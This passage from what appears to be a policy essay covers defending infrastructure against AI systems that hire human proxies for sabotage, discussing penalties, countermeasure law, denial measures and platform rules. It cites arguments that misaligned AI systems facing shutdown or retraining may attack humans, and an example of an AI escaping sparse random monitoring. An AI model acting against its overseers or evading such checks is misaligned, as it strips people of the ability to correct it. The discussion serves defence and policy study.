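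Some AI systems will have to carry out court orders, for instance when a bank's system freezes a convicted fraudster's account. A developer could allow this in the non-retaliation rule without adding an exception for proxies. The order would bind the bank whether or not a hostile AI system was involved, and the bank's system would have no part in choosing whom to punish.

Without an exception, some paid saboteurs will escape punishment. This is a real drawback, and it would grow if AI-directed attacks became common and courts did nothing about them. Even then, it would be better to help courts reach more of the saboteurs than to let the defender punish people. If the defender had that power, any technician or engineer could be punished by mistake, and anyone who learned how to cause such mistakes could use them to harm people.

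## Measures against the sender and the route that leave people protected

A defender that can't punish people can still make attacks through them less rewarding. Any measure should lower what the sender expects to gain and leave every person as well protected as before. A proxy exception might lower the sender's expected gain, but it leaves some people less protected. The alternatives are penalties on the sender, obstacles on the route through the person, and rules that courts and hiring platforms apply.

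### What an AI system can lose

A penalty deters a sender only if the sender counts it as a reason not to act. Nerantzi and Sartor argue in *Hard AI Crime* (2024) that AI systems can do this even though nobody can meaningfully blame them. In their example, a trading agent manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts to prevent it. No human or machine deserves punishment for that, but the agent counts a sanction as an expense, so the prospect of one can change what it does.

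Krook doubts that punishing an AI system is feasible, and compares AI agents to psychopaths, who feel no guilt. But companies feel no guilt either, and they still try to avoid fines. Krook's more serious objection is that AI systems can be copied. If a court punishes one instance of a model, the user can open a new chat and commit the same crime again. If it punishes the whole model, the penalty also falls on instances that did nothing wrong. Giving each agent an identity number doesn't help if a new agent can get a new number.

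One answer is to take away resources that the system can't copy. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that an AI system needs money, energy and especially computing power, whatever its goals are. They propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An act would count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate, and the AI system in charge could lend limited permissions to other agents. If an A-corp hired the technician, a court could fine the A-corp without working out which copy had written the messages. The system in charge would also have reason to lend permissions carefully, because a rogue agent could waste the A-corp's assets or get it fined.

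This is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet, and a hostile sender would rather stay unregistered. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, so they suggest making registration a condition of access to things like computing power and the American market.

| What the sender could lose | When the loss matters to it | Who else may suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a service | It needs the service and can't easily open another account | Honest users of the same account |
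| Computing power | It rents its machines | Its owner and other users |
| Money | It controls money that it can't quickly replace | Its owner, who legally owns the money |
| Future cooperation | It expects to keep dealing with the same parties | Those parties |

A system that expects to lose all of this anyway has no reason to fear a penalty. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that misaligned AI systems are in this position under current law. Such a system is its owner's property, and an owner who discovers it has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it.

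They model the resulting conflict as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI systems, in which defecting means attacking the other side to disable it permanently. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. The result depends on the order of these payoffs rather than their exact values, and it could change if the costs and benefits of conflict were different.

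Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. Humans and AI systems would then gain more from repeated trade than from conflict, and AI systems would have something to lose. Courts could take more money for larger violations, or bar a system from a market as they might disbar a dishonest lawyer.

Giving AI systems property they could lose also gives them money to hire human proxies. A system with $50,000 could pay 25 technicians $2,000 each. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights could make some AI systems more dangerous, and would pair those rights with duties, such as disclosing information to regulators and not investing in weapons. A duty to report every payment the system makes to a person would be a sensible addition. Defenders don't have to wait for any of this, since a sender that relies on a commercial account can already lose that account.

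### When the penalty falls on the owner

Since an AI system can't legally own anything today, emptying "its" bank account takes money from a human. A defender that did this as a penalty would break the non-retaliation rule, even if it named the AI system as its target. Shutting the system down can also hurt its users.

Legal scholars disagree about how much responsibility owners should bear. Arbel and colleagues would hold an A-corp's owners responsible when the owners could reasonably have prevented the harm, but they don't think owner liability is enough. They imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. They think it would be perverse if the law could hold only Wal-Mart responsible, because the employee knows the plan and can prevent the murders by not committing them. An AI agent can likewise do things that a careful owner could not have predicted.

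A Max Planck Institute project on AI crime takes nearly the opposite view. It would build respect for the law into AI agents beforehand and punish only the humans who fail to do so or who delegate carelessly. The law review article *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* finds a coherent theoretical case for punishing AI systems, but rejects the idea because it could have serious drawbacks and would require radical legal changes. It prefers modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, and possibly wider civil liability.

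The defender doesn't need to settle this dispute if it limits its penalties to withdrawing what it or the water company provides, such as access, data and business. If a penalty would take property from a human, the defender should leave the decision to a court. It should also find out who else uses an account before closing it, and give honest users another way to get the service. These limits weaken the penalties, but they keep the defender from punishing owners while calling it something else.

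### Borrowing from the law of countermeasures

States face a similar problem, since no world police force will punish a state that wrongs them. The International Law Commission (2001) therefore set conditions on countermeasures. A countermeasure, such as freezing another state's assets, would normally break an obligation to that state, but the law excuses it because that state broke an obligation first. Merely unfriendly acts, such as ending voluntary aid, break no obligation, so they need no excuse.

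If the water company stops doing business with a sender, that is usually just unfriendly. Disabling the sender's servers would be more like a countermeasure, and the conditions for countermeasures apply fairly well here.

| Condition for states | A version for the defender |
|---|---|
| Act only against the responsible state | Penalise the system that directed the technician, not every system on the same host |
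| Aim to end the wrong and get it repaired | Lift the penalty once the sender stops and makes good the damage |
| Choose reversible measures where possible | Suspend an account instead of deleting the system |
| Stay in proportion to the injury | Don't cut off a whole company over one bribe |
| Demand compliance and offer to negotiate | Warn the sender and its owner, and let them reply |
| Respect fundamental human rights | Never interrupt anyone's water or medical care |

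A state that acts on a mistaken judgment of the facts may be held responsible for it. A developer could accept the same responsibility by promising to compensate anyone whose system the defender wrongly penalised.

A proportionate response doesn't have to match the original wrong exactly. When France refused to let an American airline switch to a different size of aircraft in London, the United States responded by suspending all of Air France's flights to Los Angeles, and a tribunal found this proportionate. But when Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube during a dispute with Hungary, the International Court of Justice ruled that the diversion was disproportionate.

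The conditions also bar a state from aiming a countermeasure at a third party, but they allow some incidental harm. If a state suspends a trade agreement, a company may go bankrupt and have no legal complaint unless it had a right to the trade. Diplomats, who are in much the same position as the technician, get special protection because they would otherwise become "resident hostages", the people within easiest reach whenever their government did something wrong.

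Countermeasures are a weak deterrent because they are not meant to punish. The International Law Commission lets a state continue them after the wrongful act has ended, until it receives reparation, because otherwise the wrongdoer could escape them by finishing quickly. But reparation alone won't deter a sender that is rarely traced. In the earlier illustration, the attack gained 10, hiring cost 1 and the defender traced the sender one time in five. If a traced sender only has to repay the 10, its expected penalty is 2 and the attack is still worth 7.

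The defender could threaten more than repayment, but a harsher penalty does more damage when the attribution is wrong. The defender could also enlist other companies' defenders, so that a system that attacked one water company would lose access to all of them. The International Law Commission left open whether states may take countermeasures on behalf of an injured state, because state practice was sparse and controversial. A joint boycott would give the sender more to lose, but it would also increase the harm from any mistake about who the sender was, so each company should check the evidence itself before joining.

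### Why threatening AI systems may be dangerous

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, advises being extremely wary of deterring AI systems by threatening them with punishment. He defines a threat roughly as an action that people would take only, or mainly, because the AI system doesn't want it, in the hope of influencing its behaviour. Retraining a system that has misbehaved isn't necessarily a threat in this sense, because it also fixes the system.

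Carlsmith thinks humans should avoid being the first to introduce threats, for a moral reason and a practical one. The moral reason is that AI systems may have interests that matter morally, and threatening them would be especially disturbing coming from the people who create them, control them and give them no way to leave. The practical reason is that threats commit powerful agents to making things worse for each other, even when carrying out the threat no longer serves any other purpose. Carlsmith regards conflicts of this kind as "basically the worst way that the future can go horribly wrong".

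Carlsmith is more open to withdrawing a benefit that was meant to reward cooperation than to inflicting harm. Refusing to keep paying a plumber who tried to steal from you is different from hurting him. Carlsmith admits that the line can be hard to draw. One way to draw it is to ask whether the defender would take the same step if no other AI system ever heard about it. A water company has good reason to stop dealing with a system that bribed its technician, even if no other system finds out, but it would have no such reason to delete the system's unrelated work.

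It also matters that the sender attacked first. Carlsmith mainly discusses how people should treat AI systems they have built, not how to respond to a hostile one. Still, a developer who publishes a list of penalties makes a threat before any attack, and the list would apply to systems that never intended to attack.

The warning seems strong enough to rule out penalties whose only purpose is to hurt the sender. If so, the rule permits much less retaliation against AI systems than its wording suggests, and the defender would treat machines more like people. The defender would lose some deterrence, but it could make up for part of the loss by rewarding cooperation, which Carlsmith prefers, for instance by giving better access to systems with a long record of honest dealing. It should not reward a sender for calling off an attack, because that would encourage others to start one.

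### Making one person's act less useful

Denial avoids most of these problems because it threatens nobody. Three simple measures would cover many attacks through people.

The first measure is to confirm important requests through a separate channel. A manager who receives an engineer's request for a login should ring the engineer on a number from the company's own directory, not one given in the message. To succeed, the sender then has to control both channels. The manager has to make the call, because an incoming call could use a synthetic voice that the manager mistakes for the engineer's.

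The second measure is to require two people to approve a dangerous action. In the earlier illustration, an attack through one person was worth a net 5 to the sender. If a second approver independently refuses half the time, the expected gain falls from 10 to 5 and the net value falls to zero, even before counting a second bribe. This only works if the refusals are independent. If both approvers read the same forged maintenance order, whatever fools one will probably fool the other, so the second approver should check something different, such as whether anyone ordered the equipment.

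The third measure is to limit what any one person can unlock. The technician's pass might open the pump room but not the control cabinet, and a new device might be unable to send commands until someone has inspected it. One bribed technician could then disable one pump at most, which would probably not be worth $2,000 to a sender that wants to cut off a city.

These measures also protect people, because criminals have less reason to bribe or blackmail a technician who can't do much damage alone. A second approver gives a determined sender another person to pressure, but each extra attempt is another chance that someone will report it.

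#### Which actions to check

The defender can't have a human check everything. Krook points out that AI agents make so many decisions that reviewing each one would make the technology very slow, and that people who supervise automated systems tend to start trusting them too much. It is also hard to say in advance which decisions are critical, since a routine action like sending an email becomes critical if the email contains secret plans.

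Checking a random sample of actions works badly against a rare attack. In Carlsmith's example, an AI system needs only five bad actions to escape, and its overseers check one action in a thousand. They have about a 99.5% chance of missing all five (0.999^5). The water company would do better to identify the few actions that could stop the pumps and check every one of them.

A defender will miss some routes of attack. Carlsmith describes a skilled robber whose job is to guard a painting in a museum. The robber could think of any particular way to steal it, but there are far too many ways to block them all beforehand. One partial solution is to have a trusted team attack the defences, testing each step of a possible attack separately so that the test never becomes a real attack. At a water company, for example, the team could send managers forged requests and, in another building, try to connect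 an unapproved device to a copy of the control network. Managers who fall for the forged requests should get training rather than a penalty, or they will hide their next mistake.

### Reports and legal liability

When denial fails, the defender can report the attack to the police, the platform that arranged the job and the company whose model the sender may be using. The police can question people and seize records, the platform can freeze an account, and the AI company can search its logs with the tracing methods described earlier. Krook cites the New York Times's lawsuit against Microsoft as a precedent for courts ordering that AI chat logs be preserved, which would stop a user from deleting the evidence.

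The report should present the technician as a possible witness as well as a possible suspect. Krook notes that the worker may have the only evidence of what the owner wanted, such as a message in which the agent admits it has decided to do something other than what its human asked. A worker who expects fair treatment is more likely to hand that message over.

Krook wants to close the gap in criminal law by making more humans liable, starting with the agent's user. Negligence often won't cover a user who could not have foreseen what the agent would do, so Krook proposes strict liability, which applies regardless of intent or carelessness, for risks that are common knowledge. The proposal is modeled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species liable if it escapes and hurts someone. Releasing an agent with no safeguards would be similar. Krook also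 proposes making it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, but acknowledges that this could burden people who do so for research.

Liability would give owners a reason to supervise their agents, so fewer agents would send attacks. But Arbel and colleagues point out that the risk of liability also gives users a reason to prefer agents that nobody can trace back to them. Strict liability would therefore work much better with rules on identification than without them.

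Krook would judge a developer's conduct by looking at the company as a whole, since often no individual intends or foresees the harm. Australian law already allows a court to infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, so a developer that released agents without proper testing could count as reckless. Krook would add strict liability for risks to society, as for factories that let dangerous chemicals into rivers. But users still find ways around safeguards after years of research, so a developer could be liable despite taking every known precaution. That may be acceptable if the penalty is a fine on a large company, which can insure itself and spread the cost, but much less so if it is prison for an engineer.

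#### Strict liability for workers

In the paper's conclusion, Krook extends strict liability for commonly known risks to the workers whom AI agents hire. Krook is more cautious in the section on workers, writing that a helper must know the "essential matters" of a crime to be guilty of assisting it. Krook also predicts there that courts may gradually require workers to take reasonable care. For example, a worker might be negligent if they accept a huge transfer of money from an AI agent without asking questions.

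A duty of reasonable care seems defensible, but strict liability does not. Strict liability would abandon the innocent agent doctrine and make it easy to convict workers because they are the only humans the police can find. It would also do little to deter attacks through people who suspect nothing.

Strict liability could help the sender. A technician who discovered what the device did would already be guilty, so reporting the sender would mean confessing to a crime, and the sender could use that to demand another job. Under a duty of care, a technician who had asked sensible questions could safely go to the police, who would gain a witness. The standard for sensible questions should depend on what the worker could find out, which the platform partly controls.

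### Rules for hiring markets

Workers on RentAHuman often couldn't tell who was hiring them, because the label for the type of poster was unreliable. A platform could fix this by setting the label itself, based on how the job arrived, and telling workers when software posted it. Workers could then ask to speak to the human responsible.

Disclosure is useful mainly because it makes honest employers easy to recognise, so a refusal to name a responsible human becomes a warning sign. It doesn't reveal what a job is for, and it won't stop a hostile sender that posts through an ordinary web browser and claims to be a person.

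Identifying the payer would probably help more. Arbel and colleagues compare linking AI agents to humans with the "know your customer" rules in finance, which tie payments to identifiable people to detect fraud and money laundering. Hiring platforms could build on those rules. The JURIST commentary found that RentAHuman made payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers, although Krook had earlier described the site as reliant on cryptocurrencies. A bank can usually identify an account's owner. A sender could still use a stolen card or rent a verified account from a student, but it would have to obtain a new identity each time it lost one, which would raise its costs.

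The platform could also require a deposit from anyone posting a job at a water plant or similar site, and keep the money if the job turns out to be part of an attack. Even a sender with nothing else to lose would then risk losing the deposit. The deposit would have to be small or waived for ordinary jobs, because few people would put down thousands of dollars to have someone photograph a shop.

Screening listings one at a time misses an attack made up of individually harmless errands. In JURIST's example, three workers each record one detail of the same person's day without knowing that they are helping a stalker. The platform is the only party besides the sender that could see all three jobs, so it should compare jobs that share a payer or a target. A careful sender would spread the errands over several platforms, and catching that would require the platforms to share information about their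 customers, which would obviously reduce privacy.

Screening can also harm the people it is meant to protect. The JURIST author, who was refused paid tasks in Iran, argues that compliance software often blocks far more than sanctions law requires, and often excludes the workers with the fewest other ways to earn foreign income. Screening workers by nationality would fail the second of our two tests while barely affecting a sender that can hire someone else. Platforms should screen payers and jobs instead, and let workers and employers appeal to a human when the software makes a mistake.

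### Senders with nothing to lose and attacks too fast for courts

No penalty will deter some senders, such as a system that expects its owner to delete it next week or one that runs copies of itself on machines nobody can find. Salib and Goldstein concede that legal rights would also make no difference to an AI system so powerful that it could defeat humanity with almost no effort or loss and would gain nothing from trading with people. Even an unreliable off switch would help against weaker systems, because a system that might be shut down has to take that risk into account.

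Against a sender that ignores penalties, the defender has to rely on denial, and needs much more of it. In the illustration, the attack is worth 9 to such a sender after it pays the technician's fee of 1, its only expense. Halving the chance of success is far from enough, because the defender would have to cut the expected gain by more than nine-tenths. A second approver alone is unlikely to achieve that.

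A court may take months to fine an owner, while a sender can find a technician, pay them and have the pumps damaged in an afternoon. Even a human reviewer may be too slow. Carlsmith describes an oversight system that flags a problem at once but has to wait until the next morning for a person to look at it. A platform or AI company could automatically freeze a suspicious account for a day, then restore it unless a person had confirmed the freeze. An honest user whose account was frozen by mistake would lose a day's work, so the company should pay compensation.

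The water company can also slow the attack by making any change to the pumps' software wait 24 hours. But if someone is trapped in a pump, a single worker has to be able to stop it immediately, and a sender could fake that emergency. The company can reduce the damage by letting one worker stop one pump but not all of them. A sender that deceived enough workers at once could still shut down the whole plant before any court, platform or manager had time to respond.
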